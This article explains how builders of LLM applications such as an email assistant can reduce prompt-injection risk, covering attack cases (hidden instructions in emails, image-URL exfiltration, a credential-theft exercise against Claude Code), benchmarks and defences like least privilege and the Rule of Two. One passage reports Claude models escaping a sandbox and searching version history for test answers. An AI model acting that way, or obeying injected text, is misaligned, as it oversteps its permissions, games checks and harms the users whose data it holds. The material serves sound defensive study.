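# Designing LLM applications to reduce risk, and how one fix can create another problem

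## What an application designer can change, and how a fix can move a risk

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece, or token, at a time. Most people use one inside a product, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding tool or an office assistant. The whole product is an LLM application, which includes the model, written instructions, data sources, tools, filters, an interface and logs. The application is an agent if the model chooses and carries out actions through the tools, often over many steps.

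A company that builds an application usually rents its model from another company and cannot retrain it, but it can still reduce risk a good deal by changing the parts around the model. However, a measure that prevents one harm may cause another elsewhere in the product or to other people, and a company that tests only for the original harm will probably miss the new one.

### One request through an email assistant

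*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an email and calendar assistant that makes a good running example. It can search and summarise a person's email and calendar, send messages and invitations on their behalf, and move or delete their mail, with all the access they have. A user might ask it how a project is going, or tell it to warn regular collaborators about a holiday, which requires it to first work out who those collaborators are.

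Suppose a user tells an email assistant to answer a supplier's email with the delivery dates she wants. Ordinary software first assembles the model's input. The system instructions, in which the builder describes the assistant's job and its limits, come first, followed by the user's request and the text of the supplier's email. If the product has an input filter, a separate model or rule checks this material and may block it. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox. The model can't run the search itself, so the application's code reads the call, determines whether to run it, runs it with the user's access rights and adds the messages it finds to the input for another round. (Finding documents and placing them in the model's input is called retrieval.) After a round or two, the model produces a draft reply and a call to the send tool. An output filter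 may check the draft, or the interface may show it to the user and wait for a click. The code then sends the message, and a log records the exchange.

The builder controls nearly all of that chain: the wording of the system instructions, which folders the search covers, which tools exist and what permissions they have, the filters, the approval screen, and how long logs are kept. The builder also picks the model, but only the model's developer controls the structure of the network, its original training, and the markers that label each part of the input as system text, user text or tool output. A builder who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which takes money and expertise.

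Anthropic's May 2026 engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, sorts defences by what they act on: the agent's environment, the model, and the outside content that reaches it. A builder who pays for access to another company's model can freely change the environment and much of the content, but can influence the model itself only indirectly, through instructions and added classifiers.

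### What can go wrong

A false answer is a statement that is wrong or unsupported by the supplied documents, such as a delivery date that appears in none of the emails. Harmful content is output that could injure someone directly, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon. A data leak occurs when private information reaches someone who should not have it. An unintended action is one the user did not ask for, such as deleting the wrong thread. Over-reliance occurs when users trust the output more than they should and stop checking it. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that makes the model follow someone else's instructions.

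These risks overlap because prompt injection can cause a leak, though either can occur without the other. Unintended actions can happen without an attacker. For example, Anthropic has observed Claude models escaping a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) to finish a task, and searching a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the user of the email assistant gains nothing by attacking it, because it can do only what the user could do anyway. The danger comes from third parties, who need only the user's address to send an email or calendar invitation that the assistant may later retrieve. An attacker might want to extract confidential plans, message a coworker in the user's name to ask for approval of something sensitive, or move an urgent warning into a folder that the user never opens. The attack can also alter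 an action that the user requested. For example, a drafted reply might carry secrets encoded in non-printing characters, which a person reading the draft would not notice.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software faces a similar attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by marking which part is the command and which is data, so the database never runs anything typed into the form. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that LLMs may never get an equivalent. According to his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a database has separate operations for commands and data, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides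 a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, the model processes that line in the same prediction as the recruiter's instructions.

Developers try to mark the boundary with labels for system, user and tool text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels survive inside the network. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and found that the style of the text affected the results more than its label did. The probes gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when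 the whole conversation was labelled as user text.

The email assistant's case is slightly different because text that sounds like a user's request arrives as tool output. Ye and colleagues tested this too, and in three models such text still registered as user text at 79 to 88%. Attacks also succeeded more often when confusion was higher. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away a file, 2% succeeded where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. This is only a correlation, but a separate experiment suggests that style is a cause. Rewording injected text to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic phrasing cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

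Better training might narrow the gap, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) prove in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that training cannot guarantee closing it in a model of the usual design. They require only that a decision to refuse a request or authorise a tool not depend on how someone has encoded the untrusted text, though it may depend on what the text means. A request in plain English and the same request in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) should therefore lead to the same decision.

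Their argument begins with the embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers. The model uses the same embedding for all text, so the word "send" becomes the same numbers whether the builder or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the best possible detector working only from these numbers has an error rate of ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' patterns are, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the detector is still wrong 1% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when there is no overlap. The model's attention mechanism also mixes untrusted text into the computation that determines tool use and refusals. Training cannot guarantee that the model will separate the two sources correctly, because it covers finitely many examples and an attacker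 can encode one message in endlessly many ways.

The overlap follows from shared vocabulary in the raw embeddings, but Pant and colleagues assume it in the deeper layers, where context has changed the numbers. The theorem rules out a guarantee against attacks but does not establish how often they succeed in practice. It also does not cover systems in which something outside the model authorises the action, and a builder can add such a mechanism. Delimiters or warnings around untrusted text do not count as one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

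### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary software or the operating system enforces whatever the model outputs. If the email assistant's account lacks permission to send mail outside the company, no wording in any email can make it do so. A probabilistic control, such as a system instruction telling the assistant to ignore commands it finds inside emails, makes bad behaviour less likely but sometimes fails.

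Probabilistic controls can work very well. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When an attacker had 100 attempts and adapted after each one, the success rate was 5 to 6%. The second figure is more relevant to applications that attackers can target repeatedly, such as an assistant that reads incoming email.

Some attacks also contain nothing for a probabilistic control to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a classifier looking for commands from anyone else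 would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack. Least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the access its task needs, is based on the same reasoning.

Deterministic controls fail differently, when the software correctly enforces a rule that permits the harm. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could contact only an approved list of addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's account key could make the agent upload the user's documents to the attacker's account at Anthropic's address, which the rule allowed. Anthropic then required requests to that address to carry the session's own credentials.

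### Four ways a fix can move a risk

People who regulate health and safety have studied side effects of this sort for decades. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected cases in which efforts to reduce one risk created others. They use "target risk" for the harm a measure is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any harm the measure causes. For example, Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites American government figures according to which passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

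Graham and Wiener distinguish four cases, according to whether the new harm is the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, defines the four cases, and *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, reproduces them as a grid. The airbag deaths are a risk transfer, because the same kind of harm falls on children instead of adults.

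| Case | Type of harm | People affected | Example in an LLM application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Permission requests meant to stop unwanted actions come so often that the user approves them without reading, and unwanted actions get through. |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A company seals an agent in a virtual machine to protect its files, and its security software can no longer detect an intrusion there. |
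| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A company puts a strict injection filter on its executives' mailboxes, and attackers send the same emails to junior staff. |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A builder stores full transcripts to catch attacks on users, and a breach of the logs exposes the private mail of people who wrote to them. |

The offset and the substitution both happened at Anthropic. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The blind spot came up when corporate security teams asked why their tools could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but these do not provide live monitoring. The other two examples are hypothetical, though the logging one follows from ordinary good practice. David C advises builders to log enough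 to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, so an email assistant's logs could contain other people's emails.

Protective measures can still be worth taking when they create new risks, and Wiener says that regulation has almost surely helped more than it has hurt. Choosing a measure means weighing its countervailing risk against the target risk, but sometimes a better design reduces both, which Wiener calls a risk-superior option. For example, reducing an airbag's force protects children better but adults less well, whereas a "smart" airbag could protect both groups. Claude Code's sandbox is close to a risk-superior option. Anthropic added it to restrict what the agent can reach, and fewer actions then needed permission, so permission requests fell by 84%.

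Rascoff and Revesz object that risk trade-off analysis counts only the bad side effects, which biases it against acting. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for instance, reduced air pollution and also cut deaths from accidents and suicides involving exhaust gas. The objection also applies to software. Keeping credentials out of an agent's sandbox protects them from an outside attacker, but also from a careless user or a model that finds an unforeseen route to its goal, so a builder who counts only the protection against prompt injection will undervalue the measure.

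### Displaced risk and lost usefulness

Displaced risk is a harm that appears or grows elsewhere because of a measure taken against a different harm. It is easy to confuse with the cost of the measure, a difficulty regulators also face. Safety rules cost money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy, so some analysts count the expense itself as a health risk. Wiener separates this risk from countervailing risks, arguing that spending on anything has that effect. Rascoff and Revesz disagree because decisions of every kind can also have harmful side effects, so they treat the harm from cost as one more trade-off.

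The separation is worth keeping for an LLM application because the remedies differ. If the builder removes the email assistant's ability to delete mail, users must delete it by hand, which is less convenient but harms nobody. The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code causes a similar inconvenience. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, while letting through about 17% of overeager ones. The builder can count the blocked harmless commands as false positives.

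A fix that makes an application less useful can move a risk elsewhere by changing what people do next. If an assistant refuses to summarise a confidential thread, the user may paste it into a public chatbot that her employer does not control. The assistant's logs will record the refusal but not the leak, so the builder has to look for that harm outside the product, for instance by asking users how they finished the task.

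## Choosing measures of risk and usefulness before adding controls

An email assistant that refuses every request will never follow a stranger's instructions, so a low rate of successful attacks does not prove that a design is good. The builder has to measure both risk and usefulness, starting before adding a control. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the control caused a failure or the assistant was already failing.

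Seven measures cover most of what a control can change, though each can mislead a builder who reads it alone.

| Measure | What to count in the email assistant | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion without attack | Share of ordinary requests it finishes correctly | Misses failures that occur only when hostile text is present |
| Task completion under attack | Share of the same requests it finishes when an email carries injected instructions | Falls if the injected text merely overwrites information the task needed |
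| Attack success rate | Share of test attacks that achieve their aim, such as forwarding a confidential thread | Looks good if the assistant is too weak or too hesitant to act |
| False positives | Harmless requests or actions that the control blocks | Includes the model's own failures unless the builder subtracts them |
| Human interventions | Approvals a person must give before tasks can finish | Treats a considered decision and a reflex click alike |
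| Delay | Extra time per task | An average hides the slowest tasks |
| Cost | Extra model calls and staff time per task | Omits work that users do by hand after a block |

Delay and cost are easy to neglect. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a permission policy, on a small open-weight model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, which alone would favor using Progent. But task completion under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls because a model wrote the policy and kept revising it as the agent worked.

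### AgentDojo, a test of both sides

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures usefulness and security on the same tasks. It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data that the agent can read and change through tools.

In a typical test, the user asks how many appointments she has today, and the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outside address. The software writes the attacker's instructions into something the agent will read during the user's task, such as the description of a calendar event, then runs the agent. Ordinary code then examines the agent's answer and compares the mailbox, calendar and files with their earlier state. One check determines whether the agent finished the user's task, and another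 determines whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a second language model because an injection that works on the agent might also work on a model judging it.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker's goals, which makes 240 pairs. The four environments together have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. *SecOPD* (2026) used version 1.2.1, which has 949 pairs because the workspace has grown to 560 pairs. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

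Each evaluation produces three of the seven measures: completion without attack, completion under attack and attack success rate. The first results, from 2024 models, show why a builder needs all three. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had redirected them. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged an injection reduced attack success on GPT-4o to about 8%, but it had so many false positives that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Several other defences increased completion without attack, perhaps because they reminded the model of what the user had asked for. A defence can therefore greatly reduce usefulness or even increase it, so a builder has to measure the effect.

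A good AgentDojo score may not carry over to a real product. *AgentDyn*, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer workflows and includes helpful instructions from third parties. A control that removes every instruction from retrieved text could score well on AgentDojo but fail when a user asks the assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's email.

Builders can add their own tasks, tools and attacks to AgentDojo, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a ready-to-run version. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes adding attacks that tell an agent to run malicious software, copy out a user's files in bulk or send personalised phishing emails, which the agent frequently did.

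### Counting human interventions

AgentDojo has no measure for the work of the person who approves an agent's actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two. They count an intervention each time the agent attempts a tool call that the security policy does not allow automatically, so that a person must decide. The human-in-the-loop load, or intervention load, is the total number of interventions on tasks that the agent completes. TCR@k, where TCR stands for task completion rate, is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k interventions each. If there are n tasks and task i needs vᵢ interventions:

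- load = the sum of vᵢ over completed tasks
- TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

Suppose the email assistant attempts five tasks. It completes four, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 interventions, and fails the fifth. Two tasks needed no interventions, so TCR@0 is 2/5. Allowing one intervention per task adds the third, so TCR@1 is 3/5, and allowing three adds the fourth, so TCR@3 is 4/5. The fifth task would fail however many interventions were allowed, so TCR@∞, the score with unlimited interventions, is also 4/5. The load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

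Kolluri and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the load because they expect a user to notice that an agent is failing and stop it rather than keep approving its actions. In their experiments, a failing agent usually repeated the same forbidden action without making progress. But leaving out failed tasks means that failing more of them can lower the load. If the assistant had also failed the task that needed three interventions, its load would have dropped from 4 to 1. A builder should therefore always report the completion rate with the load.

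According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier studies of deterministic defences used different measures for the agents they compared. They scored the defended agent by TCR@0, which counts every forbidden action as a failure, and the undefended agent by TCR@∞. In the five-task example, the same assistant scores 2/5 on TCR@0 and 4/5 on TCR@∞, so this comparison would show a defence halving its usefulness even if the assistant had not changed.

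Agents in real use often need approvals even without added defenses. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, can read files freely in the Visual Studio Code editor but must ask the user before making other types of tool call. When Kolluri and colleagues required approval for every consequential action on AgentDojo, an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of tasks without help. They then added information-flow control, which labels data by trust and secrecy and checks those labels before an action. This raised the share to 35.5% and cut the load from 48.2 to 32.4, without reducing overall completion.

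How unfair the old comparison is depends on what the builder would otherwise release. If a company would otherwise let its assistant send email without asking anyone, its users would get TCR@∞ with no interruptions. For that company, the old comparison correctly measures the convenience lost by adding controls, although the assistant it starts from is insecure.

Kolluri and colleagues measured the load on a person by counting how often the product interrupted them during tasks without attacks. They assumed that the person would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one, but approval fatigue makes it doubtful that someone would catch every malicious action. The count doesn't measure how well the person decides, so a builder needs to test that separately.

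### Numbers that look right and are wrong

A test can run without errors and still give a false result. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt injection benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent, though the software counted all 43 as attempts. The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. An email assistant needs its send tool to answer the user's mail, so this rule would count ordinary replies as successful attacks. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by also checking the details of each call, such as the recipient's address, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

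The benchmark's false positive counts were unreliable too. It counted every harmless task the agent failed as a false rejection by the defence, even when the task relied on files missing from the test environment. As a result, even an agent with no defence had a high rate of "false rejections". A builder can avoid this error by running the same tasks without the control and subtracting those failures. In Shaw's own test of gpt-5.6-terra, the agent failed 4 of 52 harmless tasks with no defence and 6 when a second model judged each tool call. The judge therefore added a net two failures, and it also missed the one attack that worked.

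If a test checks the details of a call, an agent that obeys an attacker but sends the money to the wrong account passes as secure. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore also reports a relaxed measure, which counts any attempt at the harmful action. This is probably the better early warning for a builder, since the next attempt may get the account number right. Under the study's default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero, but the researchers found in the logs that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. They told it to act without asking for clarification, so that fewer attacks would fail merely because the agent did nothing.

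Usefulness scores need the same scrutiny. One AgentDojo check passes a task only if the recipient's inbox has gained exactly one message, so an extra email fails the run even if the agent also sent the right one. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) repaired such checks and moved some badly placed injections, and found that GPT-4o's task completion under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition, because Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo's measure to exclude runs with harmful side effects. A builder can avoid this ambiguity by recording separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

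Chance can also strongly affect the results of small tests. Shaw's best defence stopped all 43 attacks, but the 95% confidence interval for its attack success rate runs from 0 to 8.2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2.9%. That limit applies only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

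### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

The people who write a fixed set of attacks do so without knowing the defence, but the defence's developers can study the set and adjust their work until the score improves. The score then measures resistance to a known list, which Narisetty and colleagues say the field has mistaken for resistance to attackers. Real attackers can watch how a product responds and change their approach.

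Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a public contest with more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Attacks that beat last year's models may therefore fail against a new model with other weaknesses.

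Defences that do well on fixed tests generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this for 12 published defences. CAISI found the same for one of Anthropic's models, where the measured attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated the problem and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could keep adding attacks.

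It is less clear how well deterministic controls withstand attacks adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues also tried an attack designed with Progent in mind, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than the standard attack. They used a single attack template on a weak model, and acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. *guardscope* (2026) calls theirs the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, though Narisetty and colleagues credit Progent's developers with an earlier one.

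A test should also account for repeated attempts. CAISI tested attacks with five different goals and found an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If every goal had an independent 57% chance each time, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The average was only 80%, so some goals must have stayed hard while others were easy. The goals also differed in severity, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately, because a rare success that exposes all of a user's files may matter more than a frequent one that does little.

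Results for a model in one product may not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends publishing task performance and attack results together, along with the versions of the model and test software, the agent's permissions, the computing budget and which inputs count as trusted.

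### Measuring risks that the control was not meant to change

The tests so far measure only prompt injection and the usefulness a builder gives up to reduce it, so they would miss most displaced risks. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to look for displaced risks in models that developers had altered to make them safer.

They describe a model by a risk vector, a list of nine scores in which a higher number always means more risk. Three scores concern safety: toxic output, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Three concern fairness: failure to recognise stereotypes, agreement with them and willingness to answer biased questions. The last three concern privacy: poor judgement about privacy norms, willingness to answer requests for private information and leakage of real email addresses from the training data. The researchers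 measured each score before and after a defence, in five pairs of runs with matching random seeds, and calculated the relative change:

change = (score after − score before) / score before × 100%

A paired t-test then determined whether the change was larger than random variation between runs would explain.

The study covers 32 defended models. Meng and colleagues made 18 of them by applying six defences to each of three base models, and the defences' own developers had released the other 14. For each model, they examined the six scores outside the category the defence was meant to improve. They set aside 26 comparisons in which both the starting score and the change were tiny, leaving 166. Of these, 77.1% showed a statistically significant side effect, with 83 scores getting worse and 45 getting better. The other 38 comparisons were inconclusive.

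Results varied so little between runs that even a 4% relative rise in errors at recognising stereotypes was statistically significant, so a significant change was not necessarily a serious one. But some changes were large, and retraining alone does not seem to explain them. One privacy defence increased compliance with harmful requests by 35.2%, whereas a similar amount of ordinary training on mathematics problems reduced it by 5.8%. In the researchers' three other such comparisons, ordinary training either reduced the risk or increased it by less than the defence had.

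Weak tests missed some of the damage. One safety defence did not make a version of the Mistral model more willing to answer direct requests for private information. But when the researchers gave it real names and addresses as examples and prompted it to complete another person's address, leakage was 60.1% higher than in the original model. The first test counts refusals, and a model can refuse a request while still holding the information, so a company that ran only that test would conclude that privacy had not changed.

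Side effects also varied between models. The same safety defence worsened judgement about privacy norms by 28.3% in a small Llama model and improved it by 8.9% in a larger one. A builder who switches models should therefore repeat the measurements, even if the rest of the application stays the same.

Meng and colleagues studied changes to models and excluded filters and other measures around the model. Their 77.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how often an input filter or an approval screen causes a side effect. The study gives application designers a method and a warning about side effects, but no direct evidence about controls added around a model.

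The builder of an email assistant might track successful prompt injections, private details in replies, wrong delivery dates, blocked harmless requests, approvals per completed task and personal data in the logs. The builder would measure all of these before and after adding each control, with a demanding test for each measure. To test the logs, for example, the builder could put an invented account number in a test mailbox, run a day's worth of ordinary tasks, and search for that number in every transcript, draft and outgoing request.

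## Limiting the data, tools and outputs the model has

The simplest way to reduce an assistant's risk is to leave out whatever its task does not need. An email assistant without a delete tool cannot delete the wrong thread, even if an attacker manipulates it, a request is vague or the model makes a mistake. In its security guidance for companies that deploy agents, OpenAI says authorisation must still work when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. To meet that standard, a company cannot rely on the model to decide what it may do.

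### Least privilege in practice

Suppose a user asks the assistant how a project is going. The assistant needs to search and read her mail to answer, so the application can request a read-only credential that covers only her mailbox and expires after a few minutes. If an injected instruction causes the model to try to forward a thread, the mail server will reject the call. A single service account with access to every employee's mail is easier to set up, but one wrong search could return a colleague's messages.

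Besides reducing the number of tools, developers can narrow what each one does. For example, they can replace a general send tool, which lets the model fill in the recipient, subject and text, with a reply tool that accepts only a thread and some text. The application's code then takes the recipient from the thread, so an attacker can't use injected text to send the message to an address of their choice. This does not help if the attacker wrote the email that the assistant is answering, since the reply goes to the attacker anyway.

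The application also has to check each tool call. If the model generates a call to open message 4182, the code should take the user's identity from the login session, never from the model's output, and check whether that user is allowed to read the message. A system instruction to open only the user's own mail would make unauthorized access less likely but could not guarantee that it never happens.

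Even with these limits, the assistant can misuse its legitimate access, so a builder has to consider which permissions are dangerous in combination.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant has all three, so a stranger can email it instructions to find a password reset message and forward it.

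An attacker can steal data even if the assistant has no tool for sending it. If the assistant's answers can display images from the web, injected text can make the model write an image address that contains the stolen data, and the attacker's server receives the data when the image loads. A link works the same way if the user clicks it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea to harms other than theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

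- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties in a single session should not act autonomously. Someone should approve its actions or check them in another reliable way.

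Removing each property from the email assistant gives three quite different products.

| Property removed | What the builder changes | Tasks lost | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads mail only from approved senders | Summarising mail from strangers, answering a new supplier | Searching colleagues' mail, sending a holiday notice |
| B: sensitive access | The assistant cannot reach the mailbox, the calendar or the user's sending account | Nearly everything, including project updates and finding regular collaborators | Public research, drafting from text the user pastes in |
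| C: state changes and outside communication | The assistant cannot send, move or delete mail, or issue invitations | Sending replies and notices, filing mail, arranging meetings | Searching, summarising, preparing drafts |

Removing C probably inconveniences this assistant's users the least. If a user wants to send a supplier some delivery dates, the assistant can still draft the email, and she sends it herself. Meta also allows a milder restriction, under which the assistant may email trusted recipients, or anyone else once a person has checked the draft.

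Removing untrusted input (A) is less secure than it looks, because an approved colleague may forward a stranger's email with the injected text still in it. For other products, removing access to sensitive systems and private data (B) works better. Meta's example is a research assistant that browses the web in an isolated browser without the user's logins.

An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. The agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Injected text from the web may still be in the model's input, but the model cannot send out what it reads.

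### Harm with only two properties

Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected to that label for A and C, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. Under that definition, an agent without B can act freely only where its actions matter little to the user's security, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

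The rule still holds after this reply, but the builder now has to decide what counts as sensitive. In Ayzenberg's reading, an assistant has B if it can send mail from the user's address, even if it cannot read any messages, because it could send phishing emails in her name.

The other pairs can also lead to harm. With A and B, injected text can corrupt a summary, so that a user reads that a supplier has changed its bank details and pays the wrong account. Meta considers misinformation in an answer less severe, and the rule does not address it. With B and C, it is hard to know whether the input is trustworthy. In Anthropic's credential-theft exercise, a builder who trusted everything the employee pasted in would have thought that Claude Code had only B and C.

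Even with the limit to one session, an agent may save an attacker's text in a note during one session and read it as trusted material in the next.

Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background work that a person cannot conveniently supervise. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Willison still considers it the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against injection. The objections do not undermine that more modest claim, but they do mean that a builder should not treat meeting the rule as proof that a design is safe.

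### Product modes that switch functions off

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies the same reasoning to a finished product by restricting the ways data can leave. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is optional and meant for people such as executives and security teams. OpenAI says most users do not need it.

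OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the functions affected. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so a request cannot carry data to an attacker's site. It cannot fetch images from the web and may not show images in ordinary answers. Agent mode is off, as is deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources. Code written in the Canvas editor cannot reach the network, and ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis. Users can still upload files, generate images and use memory.

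Injected text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. OpenAI does not promise that data theft is impossible, partly because companies can keep connected apps switched on. It advises their administrators to judge each action by who might see the result. Posting through a trusted app is high risk if a stranger could read the post, while reading from that app is medium risk because it produces nothing an attacker could see. Connecting an app does not override that app's own permissions, so users cannot open a file through ChatGPT that they could not open directly.

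OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in October 2025 with a "logged out mode" that removes a different property. In this mode, the agent can act on websites, but without the user's credentials. Willison called this very smart, though the agent cannot help with tasks inside the user's accounts.

People can loosen limits that get in their way. A personal user who needs a live web page can turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat, and a company's administrator can enable more apps. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a user who moves a task there loses that protection. OpenAI's documentation of these options isn't evidence of how often people use them or whether data has leaked as a result. A builder who offers a similar mode should record how often people switch it off and for which tasks.

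Users can also recreate the danger by combining tools. Willison reports that vendors usually respond to a demonstrated data theft by blocking the route the data took, but this doesn't protect users who connect separate tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services. Even a single MCP server can create the danger. GitHub's server could read public issues, which anyone can write, access private code repositories and publish changes, and researchers showed that an attacker could use it to extract private data.

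Limits on an agent's tools also do not restrict what people do with its answers. Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks*, a vendor's blog post, describes an engineer at Meta who followed an internal agent's advice, believing a colleague had written it. As a result, unauthorised employees could have viewed sensitive company and user data for two hours, though Meta found that none had. The engineer had the permissions needed to expose the data, so the agent did not need them.

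### How a fixed output format works

A builder can also restrict what the model is able to write. Applications often need output in JSON, a text format made of named fields, so that ordinary software can read it. A schema lists the fields and the type of value each one takes, and a grammar is a more general set of rules for valid text. In constrained decoding, software applies these rules as the model writes. Before each token, it rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

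new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the email assistant must label a message's urgency as "high", "normal" or "low". The model gives these labels probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and gives 0.40 to the start of a sentence saying that it cannot tell. The software rules out that sentence and divides the labels' probabilities by their sum, Z = 0.60, which raises them to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The application will always receive a usable label, but nothing in the label will indicate that the model's most likely response was to say that it could not tell.

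Limiting what a component can output has a security benefit. If a component that reads strangers' email can output only one of three labels, injected text can make it choose the wrong label but cannot make it write a web address or a command. Several of the design patterns in the next section rely on this.

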